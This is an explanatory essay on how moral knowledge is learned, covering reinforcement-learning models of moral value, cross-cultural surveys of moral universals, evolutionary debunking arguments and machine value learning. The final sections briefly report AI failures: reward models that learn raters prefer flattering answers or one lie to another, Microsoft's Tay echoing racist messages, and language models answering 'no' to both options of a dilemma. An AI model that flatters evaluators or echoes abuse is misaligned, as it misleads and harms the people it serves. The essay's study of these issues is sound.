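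This is Hartley's idea of association, plus a rule for how much each experience changes the feeling. Cushman and three colleagues had already found something like it in adults. They asked participants to perform pretend violence, such as hitting an artificial leg with a hammer. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their bodies showed more stress than when they watched somebody else do it. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found that people relied more on model-free learning when they were learning to avoid electric shocks to a stranger than when the shocks were to themselves (*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*).

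Cushman's theory also explains why the man secretly holding his dead friend's money would feel bad about betraying him. Years of punishment, lost friendships and hurt faces have taught him this feeling. Secrecy changes the consequences he predicts but not the value he has learned to attach to betrayal. Unlike the boy with the padded uncle, he has never practiced betrayal that does no harm, so the feeling is as strong as ever.

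A stored value sums up past results, so it deserves some trust in situations like those that produced it. But a girl whose parents scold her as angrily for writing with her left hand as for lying will store the same value for both. The theory also doesn't settle whether the man with the deposit should act on his feeling if the betrayal would hurt nobody, a question on which Ross and Hare disagreed.

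### Learning how much other people count

Many moral decisions are about whom to help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a child could learn this from watching other people. In the model, a person values an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare, with a weight for each individual. That weight comes from the relationship between them:

weight on a person = personal attachment + the sum of the weights on every relationship that applies.

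The relationships include being kin, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, and being a person. Someone's nephew counts as both kin and a person, while a stranger counts only as a person.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a girl watches her aunt choose whether to help a nephew, who would gain 4 units of welfare, or a stranger, who would gain 6. The girl considers two theories about her aunt. In the first, the aunt gives a weight of 0.6 to being kin and 0.4 to being a person. In the second, she cares only about being a person, which has a weight of 1.

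| | Family first | Everyone equal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the nephew | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the stranger | 0.4 | 1 |
| Value of helping the nephew | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Value of helping the stranger | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Chance that she helps the nephew | 0.83 | 0.12 |

The last row allows for mistakes. People usually choose the option they value more, but not always, and the chance depends on the difference in value *d* between the nephew and the stranger: 1 / (1 + e^−*d*). The aunt helps her nephew. If the girl thought both theories equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of

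0.83 / (0.83 + 0.12) = 0.87.

After another such choice, it rises to 0.98. The girl can now predict how her aunt will treat a niece neither of them has met, because she has learned about a relationship, not just one nephew. The model also lets her learn what is usual in a group, so she can infer something about one neighbour from a few observations of another.

The girl can learn what her aunt values without sharing those values. In the model, a learner moves her own weights towards those of the people she cares about, starting with whoever looks after her. She also adjusts them to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, a father who thinks little of gay people may discover that his son is gay. He loves his son far more than he could justify by his principles, and he can remove the conflict by giving more weight to people in general. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that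 this is how new moral views enter a society where nobody yet holds them. They admit that the father might instead make an exception for his son or love him less. In their simulations, affection for one outsider broadened a learner's concern, and hatred of one narrowed it.

So far, this shows only that children could learn this way. In one simulation, the learner observed between 500 and 2,000 decisions, each with known gains and losses, and no child gets data that neat. Heyes says of such work in general that researchers also need to observe what children experience at home. The model also assumes that people naturally care to some extent about others' welfare. In the model, culture then teaches them how much each relationship counts. Hutcheson would have accepted that division, but the model has no obvious place for a duty to keep a promise when keeping it benefits nobody.

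*A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people learn from results how much weight to give others. If considering strangers turns out better than expected, they consider strangers more. This would help explain why people who trade with strangers might come to care about them. It would also mean that there is little to support concern for groups that can't reward you, such as slaves or animals.

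### Railton's case against a moral faculty

In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) argues that people acquire moral understanding with the same abilities they use to learn about the rest of the world, and need "no innate moral faculty". He accepts that every learner starts with something inborn, such as a tendency to extend past patterns to new cases, but thinks recent research on learning leaves much less need to assume inborn knowledge of a particular subject.

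He answers the poverty of the stimulus argument using language, the case it was made for. Even a baby born with grammar couldn't use it until she had picked out speech from other noises, divided it into words despite differences between voices, and worked out what speakers were referring to. She does all this from limited evidence and with almost no instruction. An inborn grammar would not explain how, and if general learning can explain it, perhaps it can explain grammar too.

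Railton models moral learning on how animals navigate. A rat in a maze forms a map that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing. While it rests, its brain runs through routes on the map, including short cuts it has never taken. Railton thinks people build similar maps of the social world, which represent how an act affects everyone involved and not only themselves. By imagining themselves in other people's positions, they feel something of what those people would feel. This is Hume's sympathy and general point of view, with a modern account of how the mind could produce them. It also explains how somebody could reject a custom that all her neighbours accept, since her map may include a victim whom they ignore.

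The process counts as learning only if it gets something right. To avoid assuming that one moral theory is correct, Railton lists features that moral thinking has according to most theories. It is impartial, general and consistent, it doesn't rest on anyone's special authority, it guides what people think and do, and it is concerned with harm and benefit. The list doesn't settle whether Mill or Ross is right, since both accept that harm matters.

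A swindler can also use accurate knowledge of other people's feelings. Railton's account relies on sympathy to turn knowledge of someone's suffering into concern about it. If 16 experiences can reverse people's reactions to a smile, a bad upbringing could presumably distort their sympathy far more. A planter's son might understand exactly how his father's slaves feel and have learned not to mind. He fails Railton's test of impartiality, but he might never discover this from his own learning.

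### Learning whether to follow rules

Experience may also teach people which method of moral thinking to use. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) gave people realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule supported one choice and a comparison of costs and benefits supported the other. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each made 13 choices and saw the outcome after each one. They came to rely more on whichever method had led to better results.

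*Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the research, found that what people learned in the experiment carried over to a questionnaire about utilitarian principles. So a dozen or so outcomes had not only taught people how to do well in the experiment but also changed, at least for the moment, what they said about morality in general.

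The result supports Hare, who thought that people should choose their rules by the good those rules do. A participant who came to trust rules because they worked was judging them by consequences, even if she no longer calculated in each case. The result also suggests one reason Mill and Ross might disagree, since people with different experiences of rules could end up with different theories. But participants learned from consequences that were better "in their view", according to *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk by Falk Lieder. They needed some way to tell good results from bad ones before they could learn from them.

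People also learn less well from real life than from the experiment. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help a stranger may never find out how much the stranger benefited or what the broken promise led to, and may not even notice some of the people affected. If he never looks for these effects, he will go on thinking that his method works. According to the same announcement, people learn to give more weight to distant others when they attend to how their own past actions affected those others.

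## Agreement across societies, 1993–2026, and what it shows

If children learn much of their morality, we would expect people who grew up in very different societies to disagree about it. Locke thought they did, based on travel books. Researchers now have a better source, the Human Relations Area Files, which holds thousands of anthropologists' reports on hundreds of societies. Researchers can use its index to find the paragraphs about ethics.

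### Sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used this archive to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They chose seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping your group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and leaving other people's property alone. If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of all seven.

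The researchers used a sample of 60 societies from the main regions of the world. The archive had at least 1,200 pages of description for each society, and at least one anthropologist who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs, and a third person who did not know what the theory predicted checked the relevant ones. They found 962 cases of people approving or disapproving of one of the seven behaviours, and people approved in 961 of them.

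The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an anthropologist reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs showed that people in Chuuk valued respect for property.

Curry and colleagues concluded that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong." Locke had claimed that for almost every moral rule, there is a whole society somewhere that rejects it. The study is good evidence against that, but weaker evidence that everyone accepts all seven values. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies and of helping relatives in 47, but of dividing disputed goods in only 9. They found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about, so they may be right that the record is incomplete. But if a lack of recorded approval can be explained that way, only open disapproval could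 count against the theory.

They also counted a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, though an anthropologist may use such a phrase where the people he describes would not. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in punishing gods in 15 cultures, lists other faults of databases made from anthropologists' reports, including missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated ways of classifying beliefs.

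Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the research to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, with only small differences between regions. But the method is crude. The words for family values include "clan" and "nanna", so a paragraph can count towards family values just by mentioning a grandmother. Among the paragraphs people had read for the earlier study, they had found family values in 138. The computer picked out 110 of these, along with 469 in which the readers had found none.

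The passages that Alfano and colleagues then read themselves are more informative. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. Pashtun parents encouraged their children to steal from other houses and thought a successful theft showed self-reliance, which is almost exactly how Hutcheson explained the Spartans. The !Kung of southern Africa attached no value to fighting, and their heroes were healers. The researchers treat such cases as conflicts between values, in which the Bedouin, for example, ranked courage above property. This explanation fits the !Kung less well, because they seem not to have admired fighters, though they may have admired other kinds of courage.

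### Accidents

Hutcheson and Smith both thought we condemn people for their motives. If so, people everywhere should judge a deliberate injury more harshly than an accidental one. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional societies of hunters, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa.

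Participants heard short stories about someone who stole a bag, poisoned a village well, hit another person or broke a food taboo. In one version of the theft, for example, the man took the bag on purpose, and in another he mistook it for his own. Participants said how bad the act was, whether the person who did it should suffer for it, and what others would think of him. In the ten societies combined, intention made a large difference to judgements of theft, a fairly large one to judgements of poisoning, and hardly any to judgements of the food taboo.

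The societies differed a great deal, however. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba, herders in Namibia, and on the Fijian island of Yasawa, it had no significant overall effect. This is a problem for the view that human nature makes people judge by motives. But people on Yasawa, like people almost everywhere, did excuse a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire, so they evidently cared about some of the reasons people have for acting. Barrett and colleagues mention that some Pacific societies have rules against speculating about what others are thinking, so an islander might realise that a theft was a mistake and still think it improper to take that into account.

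Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, offer another explanation, based on research in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings disaster even if the couple don't know that they are related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. They still understand that intention matters when they discuss other wrongs, and even when they discuss who is to blame for incest. They seem to be considering both the couple's guilt and the threat to their society. Someone who calls the accidental poisoning of a well very bad may likewise be thinking of the harm to the community. This can't fully explain the results from Yasawa, because participants there gave answers about punishment and reputation that followed the same pattern.

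Because the study included only about 30 people from each society, its figure for any one society is rough. It is better evidence that societies vary than of exactly where each one stands.

People in all ten societies refused to accept different moral beliefs as an excuse. Participants heard about a man who hit a weak person because he believed, unlike his neighbours, that toughening people up was praiseworthy. They judged him about as harshly as someone who hit a person without such a reason. People everywhere may therefore think that someone can be sincere and still wrong about morality. Price shared this view, and Hume had to work hard to explain it.

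### Taboos and trolleys

Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) asked 360 adults and children, richer and poorer, in the United States and Brazil about the flag and the dead dog. Students at elite universities mostly treated such acts as matters of custom or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong. Psychologists who tested only their own students would have missed this difference.

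Harmless taboos are hard to identify because the people who keep them often expect harm from breaking them. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* examines lists of acts that people believed the gods would punish, and questions whether current theories cover everything that non-Western societies have counted as moral. Hutcheson would have pointed out that a man who condemns his neighbour because he expects a god to ruin the harvest is thinking about consequences.

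Some taboos survive without any such belief. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban give the example of selling a kidney. Buyer and seller might both gain, and Smith and Kurzban think researchers have found that the usual worries about pressure on the poor are exaggerated. They attribute the remaining opposition to a conviction that the human body is sacred. Opponents may still be right to worry about the poor, but many would presumably keep objecting even if that worry proved groundless.

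Sacrificial dilemmas have produced some of the most striking agreement. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 people's answers to three trolley problems. In every country, people were most willing to throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto another man, less willing to divert it onto a loop where his body stops it, and least willing to push him. Acceptance varied a good deal between countries and was lower where people find it hard to replace their friends and partners, perhaps because people distrust a friend who would sacrifice a friend for strangers. The participants were volunteers on a website, which excluded farmers without internet access, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among subsistence farmers in Nicaragua.

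In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues gave similar problems to about 27,000 people in 45 countries. In Western, Eastern and Southern countries, people objected more when the killer used his own strength. Greene thinks this can't matter morally, and many of his opponents agree. If they are right, people all over the world share a reaction to something morally irrelevant.

### Exceptions, and who is protected

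Two societies can agree that killing is wrong but disagree about nearly every actual killing. In earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues cite, 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a family to take vengeance, and 38 of those considered it a duty. A man who leaves his brother's killer in peace has failed his family in those 38 societies, but has done the right thing in many of the others.

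People can also rank shared values differently. The philosopher David Wong gives a Chinese example in another of the comments. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. A later Confucian, Xunzi, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men approved of loyal sons and disapproved of theft. The 60-society study could not measure such rankings, though its authors had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

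People can even share a value but apply it to suit themselves. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, one player did three times as much work as another, and the two then had to share their earnings. An anthropologist would have recorded that both valued fairness, but the player who had done more work thought it fairest to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought it fairest to divide it equally.

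Societies disagree most about whom moral rules protect. A society that punishes theft from a neighbour may treat theft from an enemy as a joke or an achievement. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small societies and two large ones tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. People apparently correct their judgements for distance less thoroughly than Hume supposed.

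In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities had stories that gave more prominence to trust and to moral values that apply to everyone. Enke offers tentative evidence that trade helped cause this, which would fit the suggestion that people learn to consider strangers when doing so turns out well.

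The table compares the evidence with what we would expect under the simplest version of each of the three answers. "Calculation" here means that ordinary people judge acts by working out their consequences, not that consequences make acts right.

| Class of action | Agreement found | Calculation | Moral sense | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing within the group | Wide on poisoning a well; vengeance divides societies | Condemned unless it seems to do good | Condemned at once | Condemned at once, with exceptions people can argue for |
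| Theft | 54 of 60 societies value respect for property; some admire theft from outsiders | Condemned where secure property is useful | Condemned as unkind or unjust | Condemned once people have rules of property |
| Promise-breaking | 43 of 60 value repaying what you owe; no separate figure for promises | Condemned unless it would do more good | Condemned even if it would do more good | Condemned, with disputes when much is at stake |
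| Care of kin | 47 of 60 value it; none reject it | Approved as far as it is useful | Approved at once | Approved, within limits set by other people's needs |
| Accidental harm | Little; some societies hardly excuse it | Blamed where blame makes people careful | Excused, since nobody meant harm | Excused in feeling, but sometimes punished for the sake of the results |
| Harmless taboo | Little agreement about which acts are wrong | Tolerated if people see no harm | Tolerated if only benevolence counts; otherwise perhaps condemned | Condemned at first, less after reflection |
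| Treatment of outsiders | The least | Outsiders count equally | Kindness to all (Hutcheson) or to one's own group (Darwin) | One's own group first, others with reasoning or contact |

### Why agreement rarely decides

People agree most in the first four rows, where the three answers predict nearly the same thing. Such agreement therefore does little to show which answer is right, as a short calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose you start by thinking the three answers equally likely, and then estimate how probable each of two findings would be under each answer.

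| Finding | If calculation | If moral sense | If mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every society condemns killing a neighbour for his goods | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| People condemn an act that they agree hurt nobody | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

By Bayes' rule, you multiply each answer's starting probability by its figure for the finding, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. After the first finding, calculation has

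(⅓ × 0.95) / (⅓ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.95) = ⅓,

and so do the other two. A hundred more findings of this sort would leave you exactly where you started. After the second finding, calculation has

(⅓ × 0.1) / (⅓ × 0.1 + ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.4) = 0.1,

while the moral sense has 0.5 and the mixed account 0.4.

The result depends on how reliable the finding is. Royzman's students condemned Julie and Mark but expected the affair to do harm, despite what the story said. If you suspect that most people who condemn "harmless" acts are like them, the 0.1 should rise to perhaps 0.4. Calculation then ends up at 0.31, the moral sense at 0.38 and the mixed account at 0.31, which are too close to strongly favor any of the three.

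The findings on accidents count against a moral sense that responds only to motives, and the treatment of outsiders counts against both equal concern for everyone and Hutcheson's hope of universal kindness. A mixed account fits both sets of findings better, though partly because it is vague enough to fit several results. Promise-breaking could be more informative, because the accounts differ over a promise that would do more good if broken. But none of these studies compares what people in different societies say they would do about the secret deposit.

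Even a universal judgement could have arisen in at least three ways. People everywhere cry when they are hurt because they share an instinct. People in rainy countries build sloping roofs because they have the same problem and it has an obvious solution. Many languages have similar words for tea because the word spread from Chinese. Condemnation of theft might come from a shared instinct, a shared problem, borrowing, or some combination of these.

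Common descent also makes a long list of societies weaker evidence than it seems. If 20 societies inherited a rule from the same ancestors, or copied it from the same conquerors, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues used a sample that anthropologists had designed to reduce this problem, and found the seven values about equally often in every region. Recent borrowing is therefore unlikely to explain them all, but they acknowledge that the sample does not remove the problem completely.

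Instinct is harder to separate from similar solutions, because instincts may themselves be solutions that natural selection found. Curry and colleagues' theory counts instincts, inventions and institutions as morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom complained in his comment that the theory therefore makes no specific claims about what is innate and what people learn. Curry and colleagues replied that if we assume some of the mechanisms behind morality are innate, the theory predicts several separate ones. But the data from the 60 societies don't test that assumption, because a rule that each society worked out independently could be just as widespread as an innate one.

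*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary game theory to explain strict rules about acts by a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. If an explanation of this kind is right, societies could all arrive at strict rules because such rules hold up well, even if nobody were born with an aversion to breaking them. Strict rules may therefore also be weaker evidence for an innate moral sense than they seem.

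Researchers could make progress by studying societies that lack the problem a moral rule addresses. If people condemn theft because insecure property causes trouble, they should care less about it where there is little worth stealing, but if they condemn it by instinct, they should care about as much there as elsewhere. Enke's comparison of groups with and without trade partly does this, though it relies on folklore, which is an indirect measure of what a group's members believe.

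### Agreement without truth

If everybody agrees about a moral question, that might be evidence that they are right. Everyone who sails past Dover reports white cliffs, and the best explanation is that the cliffs are there and are white. A believer in moral truth would like to explain the condemnation of murder in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who argue from disagreement to the absence of moral truth also rely on finding the best explanation of what people believe.

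Agreement about murder across societies, however, seems to have a good explanation that doesn't depend on murder actually being wrong. People who killed their neighbours made enemies, groups that tolerated killing fell apart, and the survivors passed on their genes and their rules.

The American philosopher Sharon Street developed this into a dilemma in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against moral realists, who believe, as Price did, that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels or thinks about them. Street first claims that natural selection has enormously influenced what people value. For example, nearly everyone believes that we have special reason to look after our children and to repay those who have helped us, and creatures who believed this would tend to leave more descendants than creatures who didn't. She then asks how this influence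 relates to the moral truths that realists believe in.

If the realist says there is no relation between moral truths and the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values, our values would be correct only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes. If the realist says instead that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths, that is a scientific claim, and a simpler explanation is available. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children had more children who lived, whether or not the feeling was true. Assuming it was true does not help explain why more of the children lived.

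Street concludes that realism is false and that what we have reason to do depends on what we value, but she doesn't conclude that moral knowledge is impossible. A drawback of her view is that if Darwin's bees still valued the death of their brothers after the fullest reflection, she could not say that they had made a mistake.

In one realist reply, the philosopher David Enoch accepts that natural selection did not favor moral beliefs for being true. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection has pushed us to value things that help us survive, so it has also pushed us, on the whole, to value things that really are good. This shared link to survival would explain why our values tend to match moral truths even if neither affects the other.

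This shows that a realist can explain the match without claiming that our ancestors detected moral truths. But Enoch has to assume that survival is good, and selection would have made us believe that whether or not it was true. By the same reasoning, a thoughtful bee could conclude that bees are probably right to kill their brothers, because the hive's survival is good and selection has made bees value whatever preserves it. Enoch can answer that we have to trust some of our judgements to test any others, just as we use our eyes when we check our eyesight. That is true, but we can also check what we see by touching or measuring it, whereas we can check a moral judgement only against other moral judgements and the facts about what acts do.

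Another realist might argue that the evolutionary explanation already includes what makes murder wrong. Murder ends a life that the victim wanted to go on living, and it terrifies everyone else. Those facts help explain why groups that tolerated murder fell apart, and they may also be what makes it wrong. On this view, moral truths are complicated truths about human life, so it is unsurprising that people who have to live together discover them. This is the most promising way to connect agreement with truth, but it requires first deciding what standard makes an act right or wrong. Mill could readily accept this view. Ross could accept that harm is one thing wrong with murder, but he would deny that harm is all that is wrong with betraying a dead friend.

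Street's argument applies most easily to the most widely shared judgements, because selection explains care for relatives and the return of favours well. It applies less easily to the belief that strangers matter as much as one's own family, for the reason Singer and de Lazari-Radek gave. That belief has never been common, and if Enke is right about trade, some people moved towards it after finding that they benefited from dealing with foreigners.

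## Teaching human values to machines, 2016–2026

Engineers who want a machine to treat people well have to decide what it should learn from, and the three answers about moral knowledge suggest different choices. Writing the values down would be simplest, but any list is likely to be incomplete because people's values are complicated and often conflict. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives the example of a household robot that is told to prepare nutritious meals but not that the family loves its cat. The robot might correctly judge the cat to be nutritious and cook it. A more capable machine could do more damage with a smaller omission. Many researchers therefore prefer value learning, in which the machine infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or writings.

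### Inferring a utility function

Someone who thinks moral knowledge comes from reasoning about consequences might build a machine that works out how much people value each outcome and then tries to bring about the best one. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes a person prefers. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes people's choices and looks for the utility function that best explains them.

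The machine learns much as the child watching her aunt does in Kleiman-Weiner's model. It starts with several candidate utility functions and, after each choice it observes, raises the probability of those that predicted the choice. It then takes the action with the highest average utility across the candidates, weighted by their probability.

Sarma and Hay report three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed for such machines. The machine's only purpose should be to realise human values, it should start out uncertain about what those values are, and it should learn about them from people's choices.

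Starting out uncertain protects the cat. Suppose that cooking it is worth 5 units if the family regards it as food and −1,000 if they love it. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 1% chance that they love it, the expected utility of cooking it is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −5.05,

so the robot leaves the cat alone. A robot that was sure the cat was food would have cooked it.

This differs somewhat from Bentham's calculation. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) that an inferred utility measures what someone prefers, whereas a utilitarian wants to increase something good in itself, such as happiness. A machine that tracked only the purchases of a smoker who had spent years trying to quit would infer that she values cigarettes highly. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also argues that preference is not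 enough to define human values. He suggests defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which is fairly close to Cushman's stored values. Even a perfect record of everyone's preferences wouldn't determine how the machine should weigh one person's against another's.

### Learning from approval

Someone who believes in a moral sense might skip the calculation and train the machine on approval and disapproval. Developers of chatbots do something like this. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such comparisons they build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*. The scores are related to people's choices by

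chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The developers adjust the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 0, which gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the rater picks B, the model was wrong by 0.73. Moving both scores by that amount lowers A to 0.27 and raises B to 0.73, so the model now gives B a 61% chance. In practice a neural network produces the scores, so each correction also changes the scores of similar answers. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

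Raters don't have to explain why they prefer one answer, which fits Hutcheson's view that people approve before they can give reasons. But raters can approve only of what they see, and they may prefer a flattering answer to a true one. The scores also have no natural zero, since adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction the same. The model can therefore learn that raters prefer one lie to another without learning that they would condemn both.

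### Combining principles with cases

On a mixed account, a machine would need both general principles and judgements about cases. Anderson and Anderson, whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, based a system on Ross's theory. Professional ethicists supplied the duties, said how far each possible act satisfied or violated them, and said which act they preferred. The machine then looked for a general principle that fitted their answers, and so worked out how to weigh the duties, which Ross had left to judgement.

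Kim and colleagues divide the work differently. They start from three principles (generalisation, utility maximisation and respect for autonomy) and work out the conditions an act must meet to satisfy each one. The machine then uses observation to check whether those conditions hold. In the case of the secret deposit, to apply Kant's principle that a rule must be one everybody could follow, the machine has to determine whether people would still leave money with each other if nobody returned it. It can learn this by studying people, but it doesn't learn the principle that way.

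Resource-rational contractualism, the theory that moral judgement uses shortcuts to estimate what everyone affected would agree to, is also a proposal for aligning machines. A machine built on it might follow ordinary rules in routine cases and simulate a negotiation among those affected in unusual or important ones, so it would give rules weight without treating them as final. However, its designers would have to decide whom to include in the negotiation and what counts as a fair agreement. If they left out animals or future generations, the machine could reach an agreement that everyone included would accept but that ignored the interests of those left out.

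### Two learners, one set of verdicts

Suppose two machines learn from verdicts that everybody accepts. One labels an act wrong if it does more harm than good, and the other labels an act wrong if it breaks a promise. The figures for net harm are invented, and a negative number means that the act does more good than harm.

| Act | Net harm | Breaks a promise? | Agreed verdict | Harm-counter | Rule-follower |
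|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man never returns a borrowed plough, and his neighbour loses a crop | 40 | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A nurse misses a shift she promised to work, and a patient suffers | 25 | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A woman repays a loan on the agreed day | −5 | No | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| A man gives his spare coat to a beggar | −10 | No | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
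| **New case:** a man secretly keeps money he promised to pass to a rich woman, and feeds his hungry children | −15 | Yes | None yet | Permissible | Wrong |

Both machines match every agreed verdict. They would also match a thousand more verdicts on cases where every broken promise did harm, so adding such cases wouldn't help the designers choose between the machines. Real machines would need more complicated rules and better estimates of harm, but their designers would face the same difficulty.

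The designers could ask people about the new case. If nearly everyone said it was wrong to keep the money, the rule-follower would have predicted their answers better than the harm-counter. Ross would take their agreement as evidence that keeping the money is wrong. Hare would not, and he might still choose the harm-counter.

### Can observation supply the principles?

Kim and colleagues argue that observing people can never be enough to teach machines human values, because no valid argument goes from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what ought to be done. For example, the fact that few people are honest doesn't show that dishonesty is right. They call such an inference the naturalistic fallacy, which is close to the unexplained step from "is" to "ought" that Hume complained about.

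A designer could fill the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to copy the values they observe. Kim and colleagues think this premise is plainly false, because people behave badly. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which learned to converse from Twitter users. Some sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Imitation worked better for a robotic wheelchair, which learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but on a crowded street in New York it might have learned to jostle. Designers can choose well-behaved people for machines to learn from, but then they are relying on their own idea of good behaviour, which Kim and colleagues think they should state and defend.

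On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The site has collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries, and researchers have used them to infer how much utility people attach to saving, say, a young person rather than an old one. The scenarios leave out race, which Kim and colleagues argue is itself an ethical choice. They say the omission makes the results inaccurate as a record of what people value, since many people are prejudiced, and does not justify the preferences that remain.

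Kim and colleagues are right that a machine needs at least one moral premise that doesn't come from observation. But the premise need not be a principle like Kant's. It could be Ross's claim that the convictions of thoughtful people are evidence of what is right. Kim and colleagues object that experts disagree, and that we can't check how reliable experts are unless we already know the right answers. This difficulty is real, but it also affects their own argument against copying observed values. That argument relies on readers' conviction that slavery was wrong, so it too uses a considered conviction as evidence.

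Their best examples also concern what people do. Butler relied on what people say is right, and a cheat will usually say that cheating is wrong. A machine that learned from the cheat's judgments would probably turn out better than one that copied his behavior.

### Delphi

Delphi is the best-known attempt to teach a machine from people's judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper about it, describes 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, which paid online workers had made for earlier data sets. Delphi learned by predicting the judgement for each situation, without a reward model.

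*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the workers' verdicts on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. General-purpose language models of the time scored lower, from 60.2% for GPT-3 to 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi also handled small changes in a situation. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

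Delphi's judgement about the bear fits both a theory that weighs harms and a rule against killing animals with an exception for saving lives. A score of 92.8% doesn't show which is closer to what Delphi learned. Jiang and colleagues trace their method to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements about many cases and looking for the pattern behind them. Rawls hoped to find principles that a philosopher could state and examine, but Delphi's pattern lies in a network with 11 billion adjustable numbers, which nobody can read as a theory.

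It also isn't clear that the pattern is moral. Delphi labeled throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. Its makers deliberately included manners because they accept recent work that finds no coherent distinction between moral and social rules. Sidgwick would have objected, since he warned against mistaking manners for morals.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a system like Delphi, trained on people's moral verdicts, can't be expected to do more than mimic the people who supplied them. Those people were mainly educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, don't endorse the workers' verdicts as correct, and they found that Delphi had learned biases and had little knowledge of other cultures. They recommend correcting it with general moral principles, much as Rawls, in his later work, proposed adjusting principles and judgements to fit each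 other. But someone has to decide which verdicts are biased, and Delphi can't do that by predicting verdicts.

### How language models answer dilemmas

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and people now ask them for moral advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, reports that the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger bias towards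 doing nothing, called omission bias, when a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning.

In a further study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias and another that the human participants did not share. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether Ana should report a colleague's mistake and "no" again when asked whether she should keep quiet about it, which advises her against both of her options.

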